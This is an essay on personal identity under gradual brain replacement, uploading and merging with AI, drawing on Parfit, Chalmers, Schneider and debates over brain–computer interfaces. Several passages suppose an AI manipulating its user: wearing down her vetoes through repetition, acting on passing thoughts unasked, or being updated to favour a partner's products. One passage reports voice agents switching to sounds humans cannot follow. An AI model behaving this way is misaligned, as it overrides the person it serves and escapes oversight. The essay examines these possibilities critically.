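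Parfit saw no evidence for a sharp line in the combined spectrum, where a few cells and one or two memories would make the difference between his living and dying, and nothing that could explain such a line. He concluded that in the middle cases the question "Will it be me?" is empty, because once you know what proportion of the cells and memories will carry over, calling the result "Parfit" or "someone else" adds no information.

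To show how strange this is, Weir (2024) imagines a "hemisphere upgrade" in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, in which surgeons replace half of your brain with silicon circuits. You feel that either you will wake up afterwards or somebody else will. The same question about a nation doesn't trouble us. Whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before depends on how much continuity we demand, and we know our decision will be partly arbitrary. On Parfit's view, the survival of a person is like the survival of England. The philosophers Joseph Butler and Richard Swinburne reject this and think there is always a definite answer, because a person has an indivisible soul. For them, Mara is either present or absent at 50%, but nothing in her behaviour or the recording of her neurons could reveal which.

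The combined spectrum shows that Mara can't prove she survives just by observing that each device makes a negligible difference. It doesn't show that she dies, since her memories and character aren't turning into anyone else's and only the material that supports them changes.

### If there is no deep fact, does survival matter?

Parfit also drew a practical conclusion, that identity is not what matters in survival. Weir explains it with uploading. Suppose Computer 1 takes over your psychological states, and this preserves everything personal identity requires, so you survive. Now suppose Computer 2 receives them as well. The two uploads can't both be you, and neither has the better claim, so on Parfit's formula you no longer exist. But you have everything you had with one upload, and more. "How can a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. He inferred that what matters is that someone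 in the future will be psychologically continuous with you, and that whether this person is also you has no importance in itself.

If Parfit is right, the reassembled woman is no threat to the woman with the devices. Her arrival may mean that nobody is strictly identical to the Mara of ten years ago, but both women have what made it reasonable for Mara to look forward to the future. The two women still have a serious dispute over the house.

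Ernest Sosa replied that Parfit reasons in the wrong direction. Suppose you love cubes but don't care about six-sided solids with square faces, and then learn that these are what cubes are. You should start caring about the solids, not stop loving cubes. In the same way, someone who learns that her survival consists in non-branching continuity should value non-branching continuity. Weir responds with the example of amethyst. If you prized it for a magical power to prevent drunkenness, then learned that it was ordinary violet quartz, you could sensibly value it less. He thinks the same is true of our survival, because we valued it on the assumption that it was something deep.

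Weir's example shows that learning what something is can lower its value, but not that it must. Amethyst turned out to lack the power that people wanted it for. A woman who wants to see her daughter grow up may learn that surviving means only that her memories, affections and plans continue. There will still be someone who remembers the daughter, loves her and watches her grow up. Whether the woman has lost anything depends on whether she wanted more than this, and people seem to differ in whether they do.

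Mark Johnston accepts that identity may not matter in bizarre cases such as branching, where we can reasonably extend our self-concern to people who are not strictly us. But he denies that we can conclude anything from this about ordinary life. Mara's ten-year replacement falls somewhere between the two. It involves no branching unless someone saves the old neurons, but no human being has ever lived through it.

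David Lewis tried to avoid the problem by dropping the non-branching clause. On his theory a person is a series of stages spread over time, like the episodes of a serial. If you are going to be uploaded twice, there have been two people all along, who share their early stages, and both survive. Parfit objected with a case in which the second computer breaks down, so that one of the two people ends though somebody continuous with him lives on. Parfit argued, and Lewis conceded, that before the upload this person would have had no way to want his own survival in particular.

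Weir uses these arguments against people who recommend replacing the brain to escape death. They want the operation because they care a great deal about existing in the future, which according to Parfit makes sense only if identity is something deep. But they expect it to work because they think identity is only a pattern that devices could preserve. Weir thinks these two beliefs don't fit together. The tension is real, but it weakens if ordinary survival was never deep either. Mara's alternative to the operation is to age with her biological neurons, which on Parfit's view also gives her only continuity.

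### Does it help to go slowly?

Many people would agree to Mara's operation but refuse scan-and-copy, even if both produced exactly the same artificial brain, usually because they think the scan makes "just a copy". Chalmers also thinks gradual replacement is safer. He imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months.

1. Dave after each month is the same person as Dave a month earlier, since changing 1% of a brain doesn't change who someone is.
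2. If a is the same as b and b is the same as c, then a is the same as c.
3. Dave after 100 months is therefore the same person as Dave at the start.

If someone doubts that Dave survives each monthly replacement, the argument can use smaller steps, down to one neuron at a time. They would then have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person, in which case the natural death of a neuron might kill us too. Chalmers admits that this is a slippery-slope argument, and that someone could say Dave survives to a lesser degree each month. He sees no good reason to believe this, since the everyday turnover of matter in our brains would then be gradually killing us too.

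Chalmers's better argument relies on Dave staying awake. Replacing a small group of neurons won't interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next, and if it is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout. Chalmers says that where there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person is still there. This argument is stronger because the stream connects the person at the start to the person at the end. The combined spectrum has no such connection, since each case is a separate operation and no one lives through the series. A defender of the organism view would still deny that a stream of consciousness makes someone the same person.

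Chalmers then imagines the replacement happening faster. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, all the neurons are replaced at once, which looks very much like scan-and-copy. Chalmers takes this as an argument that a person may survive instant uploading, although he would hesitate before trying it.

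Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, use the same idea to argue that nobody can consistently accept Mara's operation and reject the scan. They compare both with instant replacement, in which billions of tiny devices enter the brain, each learns how one neuron behaves, and a master switch then makes them take over from all the neurons at once. They stipulate that all three procedures produce artificial brains identical down to the last atom.

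They first argue that distance makes no difference. A scan may produce a new brain across the room, but a device in Mara's head also sits about 10 to 100 micrometres from the neuron it replaces. If 20 micrometres is harmless, they ask, why should two metres be fatal? They add that over a whole brain these small shifts come to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. The sum is correct, since 86 billion shifts of 10 micrometres make 860 kilometres, but if a thousand people each take one step to the left, the crowd has moved only one step. Their main point doesn't need the total, because it is hard to name a distance at which survival would stop.

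Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about speed. Replacing Mara's neurons over ten years requires 272 replacements a second. Doing it in 100 days would take about 10,000 a second, doing it in one day would take about a million, and an instant procedure would replace all 86 billion at once. If Mara survives the slowest procedure and dies in the fastest, either survival suddenly fails at some rate or it fades over a range of rates. They find both absurd. A sudden cut-off would mean that replacing one extra neuron a second could be fatal, even though the finished brain would be physically the same. If survival faded instead, two brains identical in every atom would contain different proportions of the old person, and a fraction of a new person would have come into existence in one of them. No measurement could detect such a difference, so they think we should not assume one exists.

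They deny that this is another heap argument, because everyone agrees that the two ends of a heap argument differ, and in Mara's case that is what people dispute. They conclude that a person survives either both slow replacement and scan-and-copy or neither, and they think the person survives both.

They also answer the objection that only a scan can produce duplicates. Replacement can also produce them if the surgeons save the original neurons unharmed, as they do with Mara's. So the possibility of a duplicate can't be what makes the scan fatal.

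### Giving new parts time to become old ones

The argument's weak point is its reliance on identical results. A forgery could match a stolen painting atom for atom and still not be the painting the thief took, because it has a different history. Weber argues more generally that a future person with no causal connection to you isn't you, however exactly they resemble you. So how a brain came about can matter even when the finished brains are the same.

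He also observes that Wiley and Koene's claim about speed would apply to everything. A tree can renew all of its cells over the years and remain the same tree, but if they were all destroyed and replaced in an instant, we would call the result a new tree. Likewise, a car remains the same car when a garage replaces a part, but a mechanic who discarded every part overnight and built the same model from new ones would have given you a different car. Almost everyone, including most philosophers who write about objects, thinks the pace of replacement matters in such cases.

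Weber thinks pace matters because of what he calls immanent causation, in which a thing that lasts brings about its own later states. A car is here today because it was here yesterday, and it has a dent because it had one yesterday. A new part becomes one of the old parts only after working with the others for a time, and it can then help the object persist when the next part is replaced. So each replacement has to be small enough that the object's persistence depends mostly on the old parts, and new parts need time to become old ones before too many others are replaced.

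He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, where a new part becomes old after three units of time. Once the process is under way, 97% of the parts are old if one is replaced per unit of time, 85% if five are, and 70% if ten are. These percentages measure how much the object causes its own future.

The same calculation applies to Mara. If a device needs a time *t* to become part of her brain and the operation lasts a time *T*, the share of new parts levels off at *t*/*T*, or reaches 100% if *T* is no longer than *t*. The values of *t* below are invented because nobody knows the real one.

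| Length of operation | Neurons replaced per second | Old parts at the end, if a device needs an hour | Old parts at the end, if a device needs a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 272 | 99.999% | 99.8% |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 99.96% | 93% |
| One day | 1 million | 96% | 0% |
| One hour | 24 million | 0% | 0% |
| An instant | All at once | 0% | 0% |

Mara's ten-year plan is safe on either assumption, and the instant replacement fails on both. Whether she could have the operation in a day depends on how long a device takes to settle in. Neurons work in thousandths of a second, so one could argue that a device has settled in after exchanging signals with its neighbours for one second. In that case, even during a one-minute operation, about 98% of the parts at any moment would be original neurons or devices that had already settled in. Anyone who insists that settling in takes weeks would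 need to explain what still has to happen after the first second.

Weber's account gives a reason to prefer the slow procedure, but it also has a consequence he doesn't discuss. Suppose that surgeons install all of Mara's devices alongside her neurons, and that each pair shares the work for a month. The devices should count as old parts by then, so the surgeons could remove every neuron at once without breaking the chain. On this account, the speed of removal doesn't matter as long as the new parts have worked in the brain before the old ones go. In Wiley and Koene's version, the devices only monitor the neurons until the master switch flips, which is why Weber counts them as newcomers.

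Parfit compared two treatments for a diseased brain. In one, the surgeon replaces the brain with replica parts, a hundredth at a time. In the other, the surgeon removes the whole brain and then inserts all the replicas. The treatments differ only in the order of the removals and insertions, and Parfit found it hard to believe that this order could decide between life and death. Weber can answer that the replicas work with the original brain in the first treatment but never meet it in the second. This is a real physical difference, but it can come in any degree. Weber accepts that somewhere between replacement over ten years and replacement in an instant, there must therefore be either a hidden sharp boundary or a range of cases in which survival is unsettled. He thinks we already accept this for trees and cars, but admits that it is much harder to accept about ourselves.

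Chalmers questions the comparison. Whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship may depend only on how we choose to define "same ship", but most of us feel that a definition couldn't settle whether we ourselves survive. If that feeling is correct, examples about ships and cars can't tell us much about Mara. Parfit thought it was mistaken, in which case the examples can help, but the answer matters less than we supposed. Weber argues that it is reasonable to prefer the gradual operation, though he doesn't claim to have proved that Mara survives it. Anyone unsure which theory is true risks little by preferring it, since no theory considered here gives Mara a worse chance of survival than the patient who chooses the scan.

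### What philosophers and other people believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online poll of academic philosophers, 27.5% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is survival, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death, and 18.4% gave other answers. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey. This question went to a random sixth of them and to anyone willing to answer extra questions, and about a thousand people answered it. The result may therefore overrepresent people who enjoy such puzzles.

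PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives the full wording as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" It doesn't specify whether the replacement happens slowly or all at once, or whether the emulation is in the old body. Someone who thinks Mara survives but a scanned patient dies would have had to guess which case the organisers meant. The figures also combine worries about identity and consciousness, since a philosopher who believes an emulation feels nothing has a separate reason to answer "death".

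The same philosophers were less pessimistic about a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, with 35.2% saying the traveller survives and 40.1% saying the traveller dies. Part of the gap between this case and uploading may reflect doubts about digital minds, since the rebuilt traveller has a living brain. On personal identity in general, 43.7% favoured a psychological view, 19.1% a biological one and 14.9% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. More philosophers hold a psychological view than think that uploading is survival.

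Opinions about such cases partly follow theories of personal identity. In the 2009 survey, which Chalmers cites, 67% of respondents with a psychological view said that teletransportation was survival and 22% said it was death. Among those with a biological view, 12% said survival and 70% said death. Overall, 38% chose survival and 31% death in 2009, while death was the more common answer in 2020. The later survey included a wider group and counted skipped questions differently, so the shift may not mean that people changed their minds.

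There is much less research on the general public, and it mostly concerns whether people approve of uploading. One finding is that people who are more afraid of death approve of it more. But people can approve of uploading without expecting to survive it, so this tells us little about what they think would happen to Mara. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a poll of 312 neuroscientists on a narrower question, how memories are stored. They largely agreed that memories have a physical basis, rather than depending on activity that stops when a brain is preserved. That makes it more plausible that a scan could capture someone's memories, but not that the person would survive in the copy.

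Chalmers predicts that if gradual replacement became common, the public would quickly come to accept that patients survive it. Patients would go home and say that everything seemed the same, and their families would find it faintly ridiculous to suppose that the surgeons had killed them. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would believe it even if he were wrong about survival, because a woman who had unknowingly taken Mara's place would be just as sure that she was Mara.

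## Does adding AI to a brain change who the person is?

Merging with AI is meant to alter the mind itself, whereas Mara's devices alter only what her mind runs on. People who want an AI system connected to their brains hope to remember more, think faster or reach conclusions they could not reach alone.

The two procedures therefore worry different people. Someone who believes she is her living brain has reason to refuse Mara's devices but might accept an AI system that leaves every neuron in place. Someone who believes she consists of her memories, intentions and character can accept the devices and still fear the AI system, because it would alter those things.

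### Schneider's warning

Susan Schneider, who proposed the chip test, thinks that a person who merges with AI may end her own life without knowing it. In *The Future of the Mind* (Schneider, 2019), she describes someone who adds a chip to improve her working memory, years later adds another that connects her to the internet, and then keeps adding more. Schneider asks at what point this person is no longer herself.

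Schneider and the philosopher Cody Turner develop the example in *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020). They imagine a shop in 2045 where one product gives the buyer a savant's gift for mathematics and another the meditative states of a Zen master. The most ambitious product, Merge, moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They argue that before buying Merge, a customer needs to know her essential properties, the features she can't lose without ceasing to exist. Philosophers disagree about what these are, but on several leading theories Merge would remove one, so the customer would cease to exist even though the resulting being would have her memories and feel sure that it was her.

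Schneider uses "brain drain" for the gradual loss of a person as chips replace parts of their brain. The Next Web's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019) reports her view that replacing a few parts would do no great harm, but that any line for when the person is lost, whether at 15% or 75%, seems arbitrary. She told John Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she would stick to slow, biological enhancements, although she might take a chance on some chips if she had a month to live.

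Her warning combines two dangers. The first is losing brain tissue, which threatens Mara as much as it threatens a customer of Merge. The second is that memory and character might change so much that nobody continuous with the customer remains. Only the second danger is specific to merging, and it is a problem for people who recommend it. An extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, published in Nautilus, explains that many of them follow the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who compares himself to the pattern that water makes rushing past rocks in a stream. The water changes constantly, but the pattern lasts. This theory makes a change of material look harmless, but it doesn't reassure someone whose pattern is about to change.

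Kurzweil could reply that a person's pattern can develop, as a child's does when she grows up. The pace of change also matters, because Parfit required a person to have at least half as many psychological links from one day to the next as people have in ordinary life. Suppose Merge replaces 0.1% of a customer's remaining memories and traits each day (an invented figure). She keeps 99.9% each day, which passes Parfit's test, but after five years only about 16% of what she started with is left (0.999^1,826 ≈ 0.16). On the psychological theory she has survived, though she may still wonder whether enough of her is left to enjoy what she paid for.

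### The jewel

Schneider illustrates her argument with a science-fiction story, *Learning to Be Me* (Egan, 1995), first published in 1990. Almost everyone in it has a small computer in the skull called the jewel. The jewel receives everything the person's senses receive, and a device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's. Whenever they differ, the teacher rebuilds the jewel slightly until they match. By their early thirties, most people have had an operation that gives the jewel control of the body. Surgeons check for a week that the jewel's outputs match the brain's, then scrape out the brain and replace it with spongy tissue that can't think.

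The narrator is terrified of this and once runs away from the hospital. Two months before his second appointment, he is shopping online and decides to order apples, but his hand moves on to the next item. He can't stop it or cry out. At first he thinks the jewel has taken over early, then he realises that he is the jewel. The teacher has broken down, so nothing corrects his thoughts, and they have begun to diverge from those of the brain that has always moved the body. He keeps quiet, undergoes the operation and takes control, while the brain spends its last week helpless.

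The news item *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide* quotes Schneider's use of the story in the Financial Times. She argues that the jewel can't be you because your brain and your consciousness exist alongside it. She finds it implausible that your consciousness would jump into the jewel when surgeons destroy your brain, so she concludes that you have probably killed yourself.

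That seems right about the jewel, but the jewel is a poor model of merger. For 28 years it takes in information without affecting anything the man does, so when it takes over, it is a separate copy. An AI system that had helped someone think for 28 years would have contributed to most of what she remembered and cared about, so more of her might survive if her brain were destroyed. The story's treatment of control is more relevant to merger. The narrator had always felt that he was moving his own hand because it always did what he wanted, but he had no control at all.

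### Adding without taking away

Turner and Schneider don't reject enhancement, but they recommend that AI supplement healthy brain tissue and never replace it, so that a customer doesn't die if it turns out that she is her brain. They also want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about personal identity, much as many American hospitals require patients to see a counsellor before a genetic test.

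On a psychological theory of identity, they argue, some enhancements might even help a person continue to exist. An enhancement that lets a woman with Alzheimer's disease recall memories she would otherwise have lost gives her more links to her past. They add that photographs may put her in closer touch with past events than memory does, since a photograph arguably lets us see the thing itself. This is less convincing, because although she could learn what happened at a forgotten birthday from a perfect film of it, someone else could learn the same thing without becoming connected to her childhood.

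Turner and Schneider are less sure about narrative theories, such as Marya Schechtman's and Anthony Rudd's, on which a person must also be able to tell a story that connects her life. A lifelog, a wearable camera whose pictures software edits into a sequence, could help her tell that story or start telling it for her. Turner and Schneider say the result might be a biography instead of an autobiography, and they leave open whether that would weaken the person. They also admit that a very radical enhancement might be fatal even if it removed no tissue, so there is no clear limit on how much AI someone could add and survive.

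### When is a component part of you?

In a different version of Mara's history, she merges with AI without having any neurons replaced. Surgeons connect her neurons to an AI system that takes part in her thinking. Of every 100 decisions she makes in a day, the AI proposes 95, and she vetoes two of these. The other five start with her.

If the AI has become part of Mara, it may seem odd to ask whether it is deciding for her. In *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the body can already be parts of a mind. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button to rotate it on the screen, and a future player might use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. They think all three methods do the same kind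 of mental work, and that being inside the skull is not a good reason to count the implant as part of the mind but exclude the button.

Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. A woman called Inga, whom they describe for comparison, simply remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as Inga did. They give four conditions:

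- Otto rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Mara's AI meets the first three. It is always present and instantly available, and she accepts 98% of what it proposes. It fails the last, because she has never considered its proposals before. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last condition was necessary, but for Mara it matters a great deal. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, and if a stranger had written half of them, we would be slower to call them his beliefs. Philosophy Now's *The Notebook* gives Otto a laptop with a search program. He still enters the information himself, but the program affects which of it he sees.

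In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that we should treat AI systems that shape a user's attention and reasoning as components of that user's own cognition. They borrow the biologist Michael Levin's idea that the boundary of a self can expand or contract with the systems an organism is coupled to. They don't give a strict test for when an AI is inside that boundary, but they suggest measuring how closely the person's and the AI's decisions track each other, or how far the person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions.

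Mutual information, the tracking measure, can't show whether Mara or the AI is in charge. Suppose all her decisions are yes-or-no, the AI recommends each answer half the time, and she follows it 98% of the time, whichever answer it recommends. Her choice and the AI's recommendation then share about 0.86 bits of information per decision, out of a possible 1. The figure would be the same if the AI had learned to predict what she was going to do anyway. We would learn more by comparing her conclusions with those she reaches without the AI. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework and that turning it into measurements is an open problem.

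They also warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand their judgement to a machine without reflecting on it. This is a problem for Otto's conditions, because automatic acceptance helps make the notebook part of his mind, but the same habit in Mara could be a sign that she has stopped thinking.

People building such systems often rely on how the connection feels. Naomi Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that by 2035 her AI will be "a sixth sense and another limb". She has joined Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain recordings made from outside the skull into text. She also quotes Elon Musk's 2017 remark that a closely linked AI "would be you". A feeling of ownership is worth having, but Egan's narrator had it too, so it doesn't show that the person is unchanged.

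### What people with implants report

Nobody has lived with an AI system like Mara's, so the nearest evidence comes from people whose implants warned them or stimulated their brains. Between 2010 and 2011, surgeons in Melbourne gave 15 people with severe epilepsy an experimental device that recorded activity from the surface of the brain and estimated the risk of a seizure. A handheld unit showed the risk as a coloured light. The device gave no instructions, so patients decided for themselves whether to take medicine or stay at home.

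Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of these patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019). Some felt more confident and in control, while others became distressed and felt they had lost control of their lives. One woman, whom they call Patient 6, came to see the device as part of herself. When the company behind it ran out of money, surgeons removed it against her wishes, and she grieved and said she had lost herself. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert and two colleagues used her case to ask whether forced removal could violate human rights.

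Her account fits the extended mind thesis well. The device was always with her, she trusted it, and she planned her days by it. Clark and Chalmers even suggested that damaging someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as harming the person. But her grief doesn't prove that the device was part of her. She had also lost her protection against seizures and the freedom it gave her, and someone whose guide dog dies may grieve in much the same way. The sample was six of the trial's 15 volunteers, who described changes in themselves that nobody had measured beforehand.

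*Becoming more oneself?* (De Haan et al., 2017) reports interviews with 18 people who were having deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt that the stimulation had made them more themselves, even though it was artificial and the compulsions came from their own brains. We can't use these interviews to distinguish a change in the self from relief at the end of an illness.

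Serino and colleagues tested control more directly in *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (2022). They worked with one paralysed participant whose implant turned his attempts to move into actual movements, and they varied whether the feedback matched what he had tried to do. His feeling that he had caused the movement depended on this match, and activity in his motor cortex reflected it. The study had only one participant, so nobody knows how typical this is. The result suggests that people judge whether they caused an action partly by whether the outcome is what they intended. An AI could produce that match by influencing the intention.

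### What would make the decisions Mara's?

The five decisions that start with Mara may not be the only ones that are hers. Ordinary thoughts often come to mind without our choosing them, and a minister who signs a policy that officials drafted has still decided to adopt it. But a decision is not hers just because a part of her produced it. A compulsion to wash your hands for the tenth time comes from your own brain, and you may still fight it. So even if the AI meets all of Otto's conditions, its proposals could act on Mara like a compulsion, while advice from a friend, who is not part of her, can lead to a decision that is entirely her own.

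Her veto looks more promising, but the number of vetoes alone doesn't show how well she supervises the AI. If two of its 95 proposals on a typical day go against what Mara cares about and she stops both, she is carefully supervising a good assistant. If 20 go against what she cares about and she stops only two, she is hardly supervising at all. With her consent, her doctors could tell these cases apart by occasionally slipping in a proposal they know she would reject, such as cancelling a visit to her sister for no reason. If she catches nine out of ten of these, the decisions she lets through have her approval in a sense that matters.

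Mara can veto only what the AI shows her. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss "System 0", a proposed layer of thinking in which AI filters information and frames the options before a person starts to deliberate. The idea has not been tested directly, but if Mara would have preferred a job that the AI never mentioned, she had nothing to veto. She could guard against this by working through a few of the 95 decisions from scratch each day and comparing her choices with the AI's.

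Bashkansky's predictions for 2027 include a harder case. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch she is having with a job candidate the next day. Her headband picks up the thought, and the AI decides, without being asked, to update a chart she might want to show. That is harmless, but an AI that acts on passing thoughts takes away the chance to decide whether to act on them. People have many ideas that they are glad they never acted on. If Mara's AI started phoning her brother-in-law whenever she felt annoyed with him, she could truthfully say that she never decided to call.

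The AI may also change Mara's values. If she approves every proposal after ten years, the AI may have learned what she wants, or she may have learned to want what it proposes. In Egan's story, the brain was in charge because the teacher always corrected the jewel and never the brain. In Mara's case, the AI might respond to a veto by revising its picture of her, or by presenting the same idea in other ways until she gives in. Either could end her vetoes, so we would need a record of past disagreements to know which had happened. Friends and spouses change our values too, and we don't usually conclude that our later choices belong to them. But Mara can see her husband trying to persuade her and can argue back, which she may not be able to do with the AI.

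The importance of the decisions matters as well as their number. If the five that Mara starts include whom she lives with, what work she does and what the AI should aim for, the other 93 might be details of a life she has chosen, like the small corrections an autopilot makes on the way to the pilot's destination. If her five are about minor matters such as lunch and the AI proposed her divorce, she has much less control over her life, even though she starts the same number of decisions.

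Mara also needs to control changes to the AI. Suppose its maker updates the software so that it leans slightly towards a business partner's products. Each proposal still looks reasonable, and she still vetoes two a day and accepts the other 93. Without the AI, an advertiser would have had to persuade her 93 times a day to have as much influence.

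## Would merging with AI make humans safer?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both argued that people should merge with AI because the alternative is more dangerous. Mara's AI system has so far affected only her own life, but their argument is about everyone, at a time when some AI systems may be far more capable than any human.

### Why join the machines?

In a 2018 interview covered by Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk compared humans to gorillas and chimpanzees. When one species of primate became much smarter than the others, he said, it pushed them into small corners of the world, and machines could do the same to us. Neuralink's long-term aim was therefore "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". According to SiliconANGLE (2019), he added at the company's July 2019 launch event that people would be left behind even if AI were benign. A fast enough interface, he said, would give them the "option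 of merging with AI" (quoted in Vice's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Merge Human Brains With AI*). He stressed that nobody would have to merge.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it, and that humans and superhuman AI might both want to be the dominant species. He preferred "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. He doubted that anyone could stop superhuman AI, and he thought that without a successful merger, humans might only get digital intelligence started and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

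Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to start connecting their brains to the cloud in the 2030s and to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Recent statements from Altman and his company sound calmer. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a 2025 essay in which he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI gave usefulness as a reason for the investment. It described brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to work with AI, because technology becomes more powerful when people can express their intentions more directly. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes a May 2026 post in which Altman said OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them.

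Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limits strict enough to stop people from building dangerous AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, so people will probably gamble on building it. It argues that they will then need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world.

This case for merging combines four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

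- A faster connection between brains and computers would keep people in control of AI.
- People who merged with AI could keep up with AI systems that work alone.
- An AI that was part of you would share your interests, so it wouldn't harm you.
- If many people merged, no government or company could monopolise advanced intelligence.

### Is the connection too slow?

Musk once said that people "have a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with machines. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote this remark and call the belief behind it "the Musk illusion". They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whichever part of the body a person uses. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

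A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. The typist's fingers might be the limit, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, a player studies the scrambled cube, covers their eyes and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

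The figures Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough average. That is far below the 1.6 billion bits per second that the light-sensing cone cells of one eye can transmit. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through Neuralink at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Neuralink's best users already control a cursor at about that rate, though cursor scores count choices between targets on a screen and aren't strictly comparable.

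Paradromics, which makes a competing implant, disputes the estimate in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. It considers 14 groups of joints that can each take ten positions. One snapshot of the body then contains about 46.5 bits, and ten snapshots a second give 465 bits per second. But this assumes that every joint could be in any position at every moment. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is usually still bent, so real movement carries much less information. The company's better argument is that a paralysed person may want to play golf themselves, rather than tell a robot to do it. That is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it has little to do with controlling AI.

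The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, but he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024, in The New York Times). Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a later comment in which Sauerbrei and a colleague again distinguish deliberate thinking from movement. Supervising an AI system is deliberate work, so the objection doesn't help Musk's case.

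Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang doubts that such a stream could be thousands of times faster. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the timing of their brain rhythms hardly changed, possibly because the brain has to keep pace with muscles whose basic machinery stayed the same. Better implants could still make fewer errors and demand less effort. On Jiang's account, the gains would shrink once speed depended mainly on how quickly the person could decide what to do next.

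An interface could send data faster by not waiting for the person to decide what to send. An implant might detect a word that someone is about to say, a word they are reading silently, and a word they have chosen to keep to themselves. If the software passed on all three, the data rate would go up, but the person would have meant to say only one of them. Jiang therefore counts something as the user's own communication only if the user has selected and confirmed it. A person who wants to control an AI system needs it to respond to her decisions, and reading her other thoughts faster doesn't let her make more decisions.

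Control also depends on understanding what the AI is doing. A stop command takes only one bit, but knowing when to send it may take hours of reading. Xie and Alanwar cite a reading speed of about 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, Mara would need three and a half hours to read a 50,000-word account of her AI's work, and the AI could write another in minutes.

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that sending more data into the brain would do little good unless the parts that interpret the data also improved. The eye already sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. He thought a screen gives a healthy person most of what an implant could, without surgery. An implant that did some of the interpreting itself would avoid this objection, but Mara would then be relying on the AI's judgement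 about the AI.

### Could merged people keep up?

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav points out that Bostrom's chapter asked whether brain interfaces could produce superintelligence, not whether the result would be safe. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. niplav reviews the arguments about safety on both sides.

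One of niplav's arguments concerns competition. An AI limits what it and a person can do together while it is worse than the person at most parts of a job, but once it is better at most of them, the person becomes the limit. In an invented example, a project takes nine hours of work by Mara's AI and one hour of her own judgement. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes about 65 minutes, 60 of them Mara's. An interface that doubled her speed would cut the total to about 35 minutes. But a rival AI that was equally fast and could make the judgements itself would finish in six. Even faster AI would shorten the rival's time but not Mara's half hour.

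The same problem affects supervision. An interface might make human supervisors twice as effective, but they lose the advantage once the AI becomes twice as capable. niplav considers this the central argument against relying on interfaces, because they give people a fixed improvement while AI keeps improving.

AI systems that work alone also don't have to communicate at human speed. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents talked in English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Zheng and Meister expect that we will eventually redesign roads for machines that think at thousands of bits per second, and that people will have to keep off them, as snails should keep off highways.

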